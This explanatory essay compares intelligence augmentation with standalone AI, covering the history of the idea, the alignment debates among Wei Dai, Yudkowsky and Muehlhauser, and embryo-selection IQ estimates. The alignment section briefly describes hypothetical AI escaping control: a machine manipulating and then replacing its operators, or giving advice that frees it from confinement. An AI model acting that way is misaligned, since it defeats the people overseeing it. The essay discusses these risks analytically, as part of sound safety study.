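# Intelligence Augmentation and Standalone AI: Two Routes to Transformative Capability and How Their Risks Differ

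## Two ways to get more than human intelligence

Intelligence augmentation (IA) means using biology, brain implants or tools to increase what people can do intellectually, with people still making the decisions. Standalone AI is artificial intelligence that completes intellectual work without relying on human thinking as part of the process. Either could in principle bring transformative capability, which means enough intellectual capability, in people or machines, to change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Either might also go further and produce superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field.

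The difference matters for safety. A person who becomes much cleverer still has human attachments and faults. A machine has whatever aims its makers manage to give it, and nobody has a reliable way to give it good ones. But engineers can copy a program in minutes, while a cleverer child still takes two decades to grow up. Augmentation might therefore be safer and standalone AI faster, though how far this is true depends a good deal on the kind of augmentation.

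### Four kinds of augmentation

Genetic augmentation acts before birth, so it doesn't raise the intelligence of anyone already alive. In embryo selection, parents choose among IVF embryos using polygenic scores, which predict a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Gene editing would change the variants themselves.

Brain implants could increase the intelligence of adults. A brain-computer interface connects the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals to it. A fast enough connection might let someone use a computer's memory and calculation almost as directly as her own.

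Whole-brain emulation would run a scanned brain as software, in enough detail that it behaves as the original did. Because the end product is a program, emulation could be classed as AI just as well as augmentation. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, classes it as AI, but he separates "human-based AI", which includes emulated and enhanced humans, from systems of non-human design. He thinks emulations would probably keep the basic values of the people they came from. That is also the best reason for counting emulation as augmentation, but it holds only to the extent that the copy is accurate. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom guessed that a cruder process would come first and produce a distorted, "human-ish" mind. He thought the research would probably lead even earlier to neuromorphic AI,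 which borrows from the brain's design without reproducing any particular person's brain.

AI tools work without changing the user's brain. The user asks a program for a calculation, a draft or a proof, judges the output and decides what to do with it. The person and the program form a human-AI team, which is measured by its joint result. Of the four kinds, this is the only one most readers will have tried.

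The two routes are also connected, because augmentation may bring standalone AI closer. *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a diagram of the pathways in Bostrom's book, shows enhanced human brains as a possible weak form of superintelligence in their own right, which could also speed up work on AI and on emulation.

The definition of augmentation sets no minimum improvement, so even a spreadsheet counts. At the other extreme, the target in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* is to create many people who are seven standard deviations above the mean in cognitive capability. About one person in a trillion would reach that level by chance, so in all likelihood nobody alive has.

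### Where the distinction came from

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) reported tracking his own working hours during part of 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable form. He admitted that his sample of one was inadequate, but the finding suggested a division of labour. People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between. He took the word "symbiosis" from biology, where the fig tree needs a certain insect to pollinate it and the insect's larva needs the fig for food.

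Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary. He thought machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of what it does, and he conceded the distant future to them, but he expected a "fairly long interim" first. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980, which left perhaps five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it. He added that the fifteen might be 10 or 500. A good part of the case for augmentation by AI tools still depends on how long that period lasts.

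In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart turned a similar idea into a research programme. He wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person and their physical tools, language and working methods. His example is an architect designing a building at a screen three feet across. The architect makes every design decision, while a computer, the "clerk", redraws the hillside as he excavates it and works out that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Engelbart planned to pursue the quickest gains in effectiveness first, then use them to pursue the next ones. He proposed to start with computer programmers, presumably because better programmers would build better aids.

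Three years later the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, described a similar loop with no person in it. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good wrote that human survival depended on building it early.

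Whether the explosion follows depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the assumption that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If returns diminish instead, with a first gain of 10 per cent and each later gain half the one before, the gains continue forever but compound to only about 21 per cent. Chalmers considers the thesis open to dispute but finds the case for an explosion good enough to take seriously. He suspects that if anything prevents one, it will be a lack of motivation to continue, in people or in the machines.

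In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) listed four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arise: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He observed that people usually had only an AI project in mind. He called the approach through networks and interfaces Intelligence Amplification (IA), in contrast to AI, and thought it was very likely the easier route. The abbreviation is still used, though many writers now say "augmentation".

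He understood IA broadly, counting every improvement in people's access to information as in some sense a gain over natural intelligence. He thought someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test. By that standard, superhuman intelligence already existed by 1993 and had caused little disturbance. This is a reason to judge capability by its effects on the world rather than by test scores.

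### The alignment problem

An aligned AI is one whose aims reliably fit what people want, and the alignment problem is how to make one. (Texts from before about 2015 call such a system "Friendly AI".) Luke Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes a 1959 paper in which Good already wrote that the important thing would be to give machines "the aim of serving human beings". The makers of a hand-written program might be able to write the aim in. If a system gets its abilities by learning, however, they control only its starting state, the learning procedure and what they reward, so they can influence its aims but not set them directly. Aims can do harm without being malicious. Chalmers points out that if a powerful system valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, people would have no reason to expect to survive in the long run. More intelligence might not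 correct the mistake. Chalmers leans towards the view, which goes back to David Hume, that a system can have any aims, however intelligent it is. On Immanuel Kant's rival view, reason itself constrains aims, so more intelligent machines might also be morally better.

An off switch offers less protection than it seems to. In a 1970 passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, Good imagined a machine that recommends its own operators, ensures they are well paid, and later replaces them with robots. Vinge similarly thought physical confinement was hopeless, because a mind running a million times faster than its guards would have plenty of time to come up with helpful advice that would also set it free.

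### The properties that separate the routes

The alignment problem is chiefly about motives, and an augmented person starts out with human ones. Chalmers considers this an advantage because the imperfections of human values are at least familiar. Vinge had hoped to find IA clearly safer but ended up unsure. He wrote that people carry millions of years of evolved competitiveness, and that a creature built from scratch might be more benign.

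How fast a route improves depends largely on whether it uses what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning looks extendible because a better algorithm or longer training is likely to produce a better system. Ordinary reproduction does not because, as Chalmers notes, doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children, although genetic engineering might change that. Emulation is not obviously extendible either, since beyond a certain point improving it only makes the copy of the brain more faithful, though faster hardware could speed it up. The pace also depends on how long each round of improvement takes. A comment under *New cause area human intelligence amplification*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives 20 to 25 years as the minimum time before an enhanced newborn could be an active researcher.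 If every improvement had to wait for the next generation of researchers to grow up, four or five rounds would take about a century.

How easily a system can be copied determines how far a single success spreads. A trained AI and an emulation are both files, so anyone with the file and enough hardware can run a thousand copies. Nobody can copy a gifted thirty-year-old, and each additional implant requires another operation. AI tools fall in between, because the software is easy to copy but each copy needs a person to work with it. Emulation deserves particular attention because it would combine motives of human origin with software's ease of copying.

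Governments can regulate only what they can detect, and it isn't obvious in advance which route is easier to detect. Vinge remarked that IA was proceeding mostly unrecognised by its own developers. He also argued that banning advances in automation merely ensures that someone else gets them first. This argument is stronger when the work is easier to hide. Cadets and staff at the West Point military academy agreed in a discussion with Chalmers that the US government would probably not try to prevent advanced AI, because someone else would then get it first.

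The last property is who can have the added capability. Licklider expected computers to become affordable for his purposes because many users would share the cost of one machine, and users of AI tools still share costs this way. Surgeons and fertility clinics, by contrast, treat patients one at a time. One of Vinge's reviewers warned him that IA for individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". With standalone AI, the question is instead who directs the system, assuming it follows instructions.

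### A matter of degree

The boundary between the two routes is less sharp than the definitions suggest. A mathematician who chooses a problem, tries an approach and asks an AI assistant to check one lemma is clearly using augmentation. With *MathCoPilot* (2026), a system for mathematical research, she would delegate more, steering the general direction while AI agents carried out the detailed implementation. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) sorts AI help into levels. At the highest, "AI as Research Associate", she provides an outline plan and an idea, or just a well-posed question. The agent then formalises the mathematics, runs the experiments, analyses the outcomes and updates its own to-do list. She checks in occasionally to adjust the priorities, and towards the end she verifies the result, confirms that it is original and decides whether it merits publication. If she instead gave the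 assistant only the problem statement and it produced a correct proof without her help, that would be standalone AI, even if the same program had earlier checked her lemma.

A rough test is whether the work would still get done without the person. The answer depends on the problem and changes over time. In *AI Mathematician as a Partner in Advancing Mathematical Discovery* (2025), mathematicians and an AI together proved a result in homogenization theory, which derives the large-scale behaviour of materials from their fine structure. The paper concluded that false output and misplaced confidence made fully autonomous proofs impossible. But by July 2026, according to *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), AI had moved from specialised research tools toward systems that could tackle difficult open problems with much less human direction.

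Such a sequence can end with people helping the machine more than it helps them. Licklider had already noticed this in some large control systems of his day, where the operators mainly did the jobs that nobody had managed to automate, and he refused to call it symbiosis. The mathematician who checks the assistant's proofs only because no program yet checks them well enough is in much the same position. If she can no longer follow the proofs, it is doubtful that she is still making the decisions in the sense that augmentation requires.

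## The argument for making people smarter before building AI

### Which route is easier

Whichever route is easier will probably produce superhuman intelligence first, unless people hold it back. Vinge called augmentation "a much easier road" than pure AI because he thought evolution had already solved the hardest problems. In his view, adding to a human brain is easier than finding out what people are and then building machines that are all of that. He saw a possible precedent in the speculation that biological life began as an accessory to something more primitive based on crystal growth.

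His claim was about networks and interfaces. He thought the project advancing fastest was the Internet, used as a tool that combines people and machines. It doesn't follow from his claim that producing smarter people through genetics would be easier than building a smart machine.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999) stated flatly in *The Plan to Singularity* that AI is easier to develop than intelligence enhancement. He estimated when each technology would arrive at the then-current rate of progress if none of the others came first: adults re-engineered for greater rationality by 2015, AI and headbands linking mind and computer in 2020, the first contributions from people with brains modified in childhood in 2030, and emulation in 2040. Since he expected some forms of enhancement as early as AI or earlier, these dates alone don't make AI the easier route. He relied more on the fact that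 investors could easily speed up AI, whereas emulation was much harder to speed up. Speed mattered to him because he feared that nanotechnological weapons, possibly feasible by about 2010, would wipe out humanity. Alignment hardly figured in the comparison, and he doubted that it mattered whether a mature mind had started out as a baby human or a baby AI.

A few years later, he had made alignment his main subject. Yudkowsky (2006) still described AI as "the road we will end up taking" in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter drafted for a book that came out in 2008. He compared augmenting human intelligence to enlarging a living bird or grafting jet engines onto it, and thought it would be easier to build a Boeing 747 from scratch.

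He argued this mainly for emulation. Running someone's brain as software takes far more useful computing power than the brain has, because engineers must simulate all its messy biology. Before they can scan a brain well enough to run it, they will have spent years studying detailed images of working neural circuits. To make the scanned person smarter, they must also understand how those circuits produce intelligence. Anyone with that much hardware and knowledge of the brain could already build an AI. He added that evolution didn't design the brain to be modified, that a small chemical change can trigger schizophrenia, and that regulators might refuse to approve the experiments.

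The bird analogy suits emulation better than embryo selection. A fertility clinic can choose among embryos without knowing how a brain works, much as farmers bred faster horses without any theory of muscle. Yudkowsky separately objected to modest methods. He argued that a technique that makes some people cleverer, but nobody substantially cleverer than Einstein, gives humanity no new ability. It might be more productive, he thought, to find an extremely smart living person and set them to work on the problem.

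He was also less sure than the 747 analogy suggests, writing that he had no strong confidence that *aligned* AI was easier or safer than augmentation. The analogy is about AI of any kind, but the case for enhancing people first depends on how much harder it is to build AI that is aligned.

### Wei Dai's argument

In 2011 Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, argued that people should probably become smarter before they try to build superintelligent AI. He assumed that humanity can't stay at its present level of intelligence forever, and that eventually either somebody will create a superintelligence or civilisation will collapse. People will therefore want at least one aligned superintelligence, which could be a machine or an improved human mind. The choice of route depends heavily on how hard aligned AI is to build. If building it took at least ten people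 with IQs of 200, there would be little point in starting with AI.

He suspected something like this was true. Building a superintelligence, whether unaligned or aligned, must require some minimum level of intelligence. People today seem at best just clever enough to build an unaligned one, and it would be a surprising coincidence if the same level were also enough to build an aligned one.

The risk of building an unaligned AI by accident would then follow an inverted U as the builders get cleverer. Dim builders can't make a superintelligence at all, and very clever ones make it and align it. The danger comes from those in between, who can make one but can't align it. If *b* is the chance that a team succeeds in building a superintelligence, and *a* is the chance that the result is aligned given that they succeed, the chance of an accident is *b* × (1 − *a*). The numbers here are invented:

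| Builders | Chance of building it (*b*) | Chance it is aligned if built (*a*) | Chance of an unaligned AI | Chance of an aligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well below today's best | 5% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Today's best | 50% | 10% | 45% | 5% |
| Slightly enhanced | 80% | 30% | 56% | 24% |
| Greatly enhanced | 95% | 90% | 9.5% | 85.5% |

In this example, slight enhancement makes an accident more likely because it moves the builders closer to the top of the curve, but it also makes success nearly five times as likely. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on what happens after a team fails to build anything. If equally able teams keep trying until one builds something, failure only postpones the outcome, so only *a* matters. Slight enhancement is then clearly worth having, since it raises *a* from 10 to 30 per cent. But if people would use the delay to become wiser or much cleverer, slight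 enhancement could be worse than none.

Wei Dai suggested using cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, with IQs of 180 or more, and trying to delay all significant AI work until they had grown up and become alignment researchers. Drugs, surgery or emulation might work instead. He thought this approach had a better chance of success, and that if it ended in disaster, human values would be more likely to have at least some influence on what came after. He presented this as intuition, because nobody had good formal tools for estimating the difficulty of unsolved philosophical problems.

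One critic suspected that building unaligned AI was much easier than enhancing people on that scale, in which case the geniuses would arrive too late. The critic also asked for evidence that researchers of von Neumann's calibre would be at least twice as likely to get alignment right, if they built AI at all. The reply was that people that clever would realise if they couldn't build aligned AI without unacceptable risk, and would then look for a less direct way. It didn't include the evidence the critic had asked for.

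This gives a second reason for the curve to fall on the right. Yudkowsky had pointed out that not knowing how to build an aligned AI isn't deadly in itself if you know that you don't know. The obvious path to catastrophe is mistakenly believing that the AI will be friendly. Clever builders might therefore avoid disaster by recognising that they don't know how to align an AI, even if they never learn how.

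*HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), an essay in favour of human intelligence amplification (HIA), also argues that cleverer AI researchers might see the danger in their own work more vividly. It compares them to someone who has understood exponential growth since childhood, and who can look at the first thousand cases of a pandemic and know at once to be afraid. The essay concedes that very smart people can fool themselves, but argues that this is harder when the danger feels concrete and near. A researcher who now dismisses warnings on the grounds that the critics don't understand AI would also find it harder to dismiss many people who plainly understood it better.

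A comment under the sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, gives a reason to doubt the argument. The commenter estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, and observed that almost none of them were trying to do anything about the risk from AI, even at this late date. Another commenter thought the count was much too high, but a revised one still came to millions. This suggests that intelligence alone seldom makes people act on the danger. It doesn't prove that these people have judged the danger badly, since most of them have other jobs and no particular reason to change them.

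The first essay also makes a shorter argument, using what philosophers call the reversal test. It holds that making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the risk from AI, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the best one, so making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk. But on Wei Dai's curve the first premise is false, since people who aren't intelligent enough to build AI face no risk from it. A second objection, from *HIA and X-risk part 2*, is that the present level may not be arbitrary. Laws, customs and institutions have adapted to people as they are, and a sudden change in intelligence could weaken whatever ability these have to restrain dangerous technology.

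### Muehlhauser's doubts

By 2013 Muehlhauser was running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky had helped found in 2000. He examined the case for enhancing people before building AI and was doubtful. He called his views quick sketches and said that Yudkowsky and other colleagues disagreed with some of them.

Muehlhauser thought people with IQs of 130 to 170 could solve alignment in 50 to 150 years, provided they worked on the right problems and weren't racing against the easier task of building unaligned AI. He was rejecting a version of Wei Dai's claim, which held that perhaps only a large team of people with IQs above 200 could build aligned AI, while a research field with IQs of 130 to 170 could build unaligned AI given a few more decades, a lot of computing power, and trial and error. If people in that range failed at alignment, he would blame a lack of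 rationality and philosophical skill, and he wasn't confident that either improves predictably above an IQ of about 140. He cited the psychologist Keith Stanovich's research on how IQ and rationality differ. He also knew too many high-IQ people who would count it as a success if an AI maximised Kolmogorov complexity, a quantity that is highest for random noise.

His proviso concedes a lot, because AI developers are in that race and he estimates that alignment will take at least half a century. So he and Wei Dai could agree that people as they are will probably lose, but they disagreed about whether higher IQs would change that.

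The same doubt weakens another consideration on his list, that enhancement might make more people notice the danger and act sensibly. A reader replied that if everyone took a pill that added 50 points to their IQ, the world wouldn't become more rational, but people would learn more from training in rationality. That seems right, though somebody would have to provide the training. Another reader wanted to ask how likely a team with IQs of 150 is to be right when it believes it has built an aligned AI, and how much likelier a team with IQs of 200 would be, rather than only whether a team could build one. This is the better question, because people die if the team is confident and wrong, but nobody had any data on it.

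Muehlhauser accepted one argument for enhancement, which he credited to the researcher Carl Shulman. Smarter designers might rely more on understanding and less on powerful hardware and accumulated know-how, and people who understand a design have a better chance of predicting what it will do. Muehlhauser doubted that the effect would be large enough to change the final outcome.

Apart from his worry about philosophical skill, his main concern was economic growth. He thought it would be very hard for alignment researchers to keep a powerful enhancement to themselves. If they couldn't, everyone would adopt it, and science, the economy and AI research would all speed up. He leaned, "sadly", towards the view that a slower-growing world has a better chance of getting aligned AI.

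*HIA and X-risk part 1* takes the opposite side. It argues that people want AI mostly for benefits such as cures, cheap energy and longer lives, and that they would have less reason and less excuse to gamble on AI if millions of geniuses were already providing these. The evidence so far is against this, since some of the richest companies are spending the most to build AI. One of Muehlhauser's readers had once shared his view of growth but came to have no idea whether growth was good or bad for the distant future.

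### Whether people could stay ahead

Another participant in the 2013 discussion thought that if people improved fast enough, AI might never overtake them, because an AI is superhuman only by comparison with humans. If enhancement advanced faster than AI, every new AI would be less capable than its makers, who could design a better one sooner than it could improve itself. Investors might lose interest in AI because improving people would be more profitable.

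An opponent replied that the threshold for self-improvement is fixed. A chimpanzee can't improve an AI's code, and a good researcher of 2013 presumably could, so the threshold lies between them. Once a program crosses it, it can begin improving itself, however clever its makers have become. The opponent also thought AI was much closer than serious enhancement, because AI was a software problem and existing data centres might already be powerful enough, whereas enhancement needed something like molecular nanotechnology. The first participant couldn't see why a software problem should be easier than a biological one.

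The two were partly addressing different questions about overtaking. A fixed threshold determines whether self-improvement can start, but who is ahead a year later depends on how fast each side improves. Suppose enhanced people are twice as capable as an AI when it crosses the threshold, and the AI then gains 10 per cent a month. It catches up in under eight months. People can stay ahead only by improving at a similar rate, and genetic enhancement produces improvements about once a generation. Emulations might keep up, since they are software too. People with AI tools might also keep up, but only while the people still contribute something.

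Even a temporary lead could be useful. *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of part of Bostrom's book, considers a transition to emulations followed by a second transition to AI. The second transition should be less explosive, because emulations would already be numerous and fast compared with the new AI. The AI would probably also be easier to control if the minds in charge weren't so far behind it. But the summary suggests that a slower transition would be more likely to produce several competing powers, which it counts as a drawback.

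### The possible orders of arrival

Much of this dispute is about the order in which strong IA, unaligned AI and aligned AI become possible. Strong IA here means a gain of perhaps 30 to 50 IQ points, enough to turn an average person into a genius. Aligned AI can't become possible before unaligned AI, because anyone able to build aligned AI could leave out the alignment, so only three of the six orders remain.

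| Order in which they become possible | What enhancing people first achieves |
|---|---|
| Strong IA, then unaligned AI, then aligned AI | Enhanced people can work on alignment before anyone is able to build a dangerous AI. |
| Unaligned AI, then strong IA, then aligned AI | Enhanced people arrive too late, unless something has stopped everyone from building AI in the meantime. |
| Unaligned AI, then aligned AI, then strong IA | Enhancement does nothing for alignment, and anyone who waits for it wastes time that ordinary researchers needed. |

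Wei Dai's plan depends on strong IA arriving long before unaligned AI. If embryo selection became powerful ten years before anyone could build unaligned AI, the children it produced would still be in primary school when the danger arrived. A closer race could also make alignment research harmful. Yudkowsky had written that if AI turned out to be far harder than enhancement, his work on aligned AI in the meantime would have done no harm. A reply supposed instead that unaligned AI and strong IA were about equally hard and aligned AI much harder. In that case, alignment research could draw resources away from enhancement and help unaligned AI arrive first in other ways.

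If unaligned AI becomes possible before strong IA, enhancement can help only after AI development is halted. Yudkowsky has since adopted this version of the argument. According to *HIA and X-risk part 1*, he now proposes enhancement as a main way out of the danger, assuming someone has managed to delay AI for a while, and MIRI also now wants a halt.

*New cause area* argues that speeding up enhancement is worthwhile even for people who expect AI within 15 years. It roughly estimates that having a way out in 40 years rather than 50 would reduce the risk of catastrophe by about one percentage point. This figure is easy to reproduce. Suppose the world has a 10 per cent chance of getting through the next 40 years without an unaligned AI, and each year after that carries a 1 per cent risk of disaster. Ten such years carry a risk of nearly 10 per cent, but the world has only a one in ten chance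 of reaching them, so avoiding them reduces the overall risk by about one point. With shorter timelines or a weaker halt, the chance of getting through the first 40 years is smaller, and so is the benefit.

In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky feared the remaining order, in which strong IA comes last. He refused to adopt a strategy that would fail catastrophically if enhancement took longer than AI. He thought that deliberately *not* working on aligned AI could help in only a small range of cases, and that in a large range it would do nothing or make matters worse. This is a good argument against waiting for enhanced people but not against producing them, and he wrote that it would be a pleasant surprise if they built an aligned AI before anyone else got the chance. Someone could consistently fund both alignment research and enhancement, though Muehlhauser objects that enhancement also speeds up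 the dangerous work.

### When a speed-up helps

How much this objection matters depends on whether enhancement speeds up alignment work more than the work of building AI. Suppose, using invented figures, that at today's pace researchers need 60 years to learn how to align AI and 40 years to learn how to build unaligned AI. Unaligned AI then becomes possible 20 years before researchers know how to align it. If enhancement doubles the speed of both kinds of work, they take 30 and 20 years, and unaligned AI still becomes possible first. But if enhancement makes alignment work three times as fast and the other work only one and a half times as fast, they take 20 and about 27 years, and researchers know how to align AI nearly seven years before anyone can build the AI that needs aligning.

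This is a differential speed-up, which helps safety work more than it helps the work that creates the danger. In this example, the speed-up for alignment must be more than 1.5 times the speed-up for the other work, because 60 is 1.5 times 40. An equal speed-up brings the same result sooner, as *HIA and X-risk part 2* also concludes.

The requirement gets stricter the longer enhancement takes to arrive. If enhanced researchers start work after 20 years, alignment has 40 years of ordinary work left and unaligned AI has 20, so alignment needs more than twice the speed-up of unaligned AI to finish first. With speed-ups of 3 and 1.5, respectively, both would finish a little over 13 years later. If enhanced researchers start after 30 years, the remaining times are 30 years and 10, and alignment needs more than three times the speed-up.

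An equal speed-up could even make things worse if safety also depends on something that doesn't speed up. *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that regulation is one such thing, because it depends less on difficult new ideas than on explaining the danger patiently, giving people time to absorb it and getting policymakers to negotiate. Suppose that, at today's pace, an effective international ban would take 35 years and unaligned AI would take 40. If enhancement doubles the speed of research but not of diplomacy, unaligned AI arrives in 20 years, 15 years before the ban.

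The two essays give reasons to expect the difference to favour opposite sides. *HIA and X-risk part 1* argues that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones. Surgery that helps a patient, for example, takes much more knowledge than just cutting the patient open. AI developers can also learn by trial and error, whereas the first serious mistake with a superintelligence may leave no chance to try again. People who can't learn by trial and error have to rely on thinking, which enhancement improves.

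*HIA and X-risk part 2* replies that AI developers can put extra intelligence to better use than alignment researchers can. Developers have working systems to experiment on and can quickly tell whether a change has helped. A new training method also combines with many existing designs, so one advance leads to others. Alignment researchers have no superintelligence to study, and much of their progress is learning why some approach can't work. Each newcomer has to understand most of those results before making a useful attempt, so the work is harder to divide among many people. Money and prestige also draw clever people towards building AI.

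According to the essay, alignment depends not only on IQ but also, to an unusual degree, on patience, humility and sound judgement, which enhancement might not improve. That could limit the whole strategy. If half of the 60 years consists of work that higher IQs don't speed up, alignment takes at least 30 years however clever the researchers become. People building unaligned AI would finish in 27 years even if they worked only one and a half times as fast as before.

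Both arguments may be right, for different amounts of enhancement. The second essay grants that alignment gains the most from more extremely intelligent people, while AI development also gains from more people who are merely quite clever. A method that adds a few points to many people's IQs could therefore speed up AI development more than alignment, even if producing a few hundred people as capable as John von Neumann would do the opposite.

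## Choosing and editing genes for intelligence

Embryo selection, the one form of genetic enhancement that companies already sell, adds a few IQ points per child at best. To produce people as capable as von Neumann in any number, scientists would have to repeat the selection over many generations of embryos or change the DNA itself. Both approaches depend on steps that nobody has yet made safe in humans.

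### How parents select an embryo

The process starts with ordinary IVF. A clinic collects eggs, fertilises them, grows the embryos for several days and takes a small sample from each. Ewan Birney's *Why using genetic risk scores on embryos is wrong* describes removing a single cell, which contains the embryo's full genome and which the embryo can lose without harm at the right stage. A laboratory reads the DNA, a computer scores each embryo, and the parents use the scores to choose which one to transfer to the womb. Nucleus Genomics, a New York company, accepts data on up to 20 embryos per couple and reads more than 7 million positions in each one's DNA, according to *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ* (Komando, 2026).

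To build a polygenic score, geneticists compare the DNA and test results of many people and look for variants that go with slightly higher or lower results. Using data on more than 430,000 people, they have linked 608 common variants to cognitive ability, and most scores also draw on thousands of weaker signals. Each variant gets a weight that reflects its apparent effect. If a variant has a weight of 0.1 points per copy and an embryo has two copies, the program adds 0.2 to that embryo's total, then does the same for every other variant. Nucleus advertises its service as AI, but the geneticist Sasha Gusev writes in *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil* that such scores use very little AI and come mostly from ordinary statistical regressions.

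Clinics have tested embryos and pregnancies for single-gene diseases for decades, and those tests can be close to definitive. People with a particular mutation in their HBB genes, for example, develop sickle-cell anaemia (Porneso, 2026, *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*). A genetic score for IQ indicates only a tendency, and part of that tendency may not be caused by the genes. A variant might be common among families who have been rich for generations. Their children do well on tests, so the variant would predict high results even if it had no effect on the brain.

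Comparing siblings removes most of this problem, because they grow up in the same family and chance decides which of their parents' variants each one inherits. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, whose author declares conflicts of interest, points out that sibling comparisons matter especially to these companies, since their customers always compare embryos from one family. In an article from UC Davis, Emily Merchant says that the latest score for years of education explains about 15 per cent of the variance among unrelated white Americans but only about 5 per cent among siblings.

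### How much selection gains

If parents choose the embryo with the highest score, the expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo is:

expected gain = (expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws) × 15 × √(*R*²/2)

Here *n* is the number of embryos, and the first term is how many standard deviations above the average the highest-scoring embryo is expected to score. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. *R*² is the share of the population's variance in IQ that the score explains, counting only the effect that remains when siblings are compared. The formula halves *R*² because embryos from one couple draw on the same two parents' genes, so their scores have about half the variance found among unrelated people.

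With ten embryos and an *R*² of 0.19, the gain is 1.54 × 15 × 0.31, or about 7 points. Extra embryos soon stop helping much. Going from ten to twenty adds only 1.5 points, while doubling *R*² would add nearly 3.

In 2014, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom published some of the best-known estimates of how much embryo selection could raise IQ. They assumed that predictions for a couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which is what the formula gives when *R*² is 0.5. A score that accurate would capture nearly all the genetic influence that comes from adding up the effects of separate variants. Choosing the better of two embryos would then gain 4.2 points, the best of ten 11.5, and the best of a thousand 24.3.

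Later writers set lower limits on the possible gain. Gwern extended the 2014 work in *Embryo selection* and found that common variants could explain about a third of the variance in existing test results, which limits the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos to about 9 points. Selecting with the best score available in 2016 would have gained about 3 points, or less than 1 after allowing for embryos lost during IVF. Gusev set a lower limit in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. He took 14 per cent of the variance within families, a figure from a large 2022 study of siblings, as the most that any score of this type could explain. The score he considered current explained 4.9 per cent.

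| Score | *R*² | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score that Gusev considered current | 0.049 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| Gusev's ceiling | 0.14 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| Nucleus, 2026 | 0.19 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 11.6 |
| Gwern's ceiling for common variants | 0.33 | 7.1 | 9.4 | 15.3 |
| Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | 0.5 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

Nucleus's figure is well short of what Shulman and Bostrom assumed, but it is above the level that Gusev thought possible.

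### The claim of 14.3 points

Nucleus introduced its Vitruvian models in September 2026. Its founder, Kian Sadeghi, announced that they could "optimise" an embryo's DNA by up to 14 IQ points, with the slogan "AI is rapidly getting smarter. Now, humanity can, too." The number has a narrower meaning in the company's technical document, where 14.3 points is the expected difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos, as Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports.

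That gap is about twice the benefit to the parents. Without the test they would have taken an embryo more or less at random, and on average the highest of ten is as far above the middle as the lowest is below it. By Nucleus's own methodology, the highest of ten has an advantage of about 7.2 points over an average embryo. For five embryos the company gives a gap of 10.8 points, so the gain is 5.4. The formula reproduces all these figures with an *R*² of 0.19, the accuracy Nucleus found when it tested the model on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry. The figures are therefore model predictions, not results from testing children whose parents had used the service.

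Data from a competitor, Herasight, suggest that 19 per cent is possible, but only with a correction. Herasight's researchers tested their score on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a British research database, having excluded those families from the data used to build it. Among people from different families, the score explained 16.4 per cent of the variance in a short reasoning test, compared with at most 10 per cent for earlier scores. Between siblings, its effect was about 88 per cent as strong, which gives an *R*² of 12.6 per cent and a gain of 5.8 points from choosing the best of ten.

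The test has only 13 questions, and people who take it twice often get different results (the correlation between the two attempts is about 0.61). This random error makes the score's connection with intelligence look weaker than it is. Correcting for it raised *R*² to about 21 per cent and the gain to 7.4 points. A second sample, of 736 pairs of American children aged nine and ten, gave about 17 per cent after a similar correction.

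The correction is reasonable because an embryo's genes affect the child's ability, not the random error in a test score. It also probably explains most of the conflict with Gusev's ceiling of 14 per cent, which seems to refer to uncorrected scores. Herasight's uncorrected figure, 12.6 per cent, is below that ceiling. But the estimated gain is sensitive to how noisy the test is. If scores from two attempts correlated at 0.8, the same data would imply a gain of 6.5 points.

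Outsiders can't check the accuracy figures, because Herasight withheld the exact method for building its score as a commercial secret. One of the three peer reviewers strongly recommended rejecting the paper unless it included the details. Herasight's own *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening*, which is about disease scores, had warned that customers can hardly judge a result unless firms validate their scores and are open about their methods. The researchers repeated their analysis with a score built from published data, to show that their general conclusions didn't depend on the secret one.

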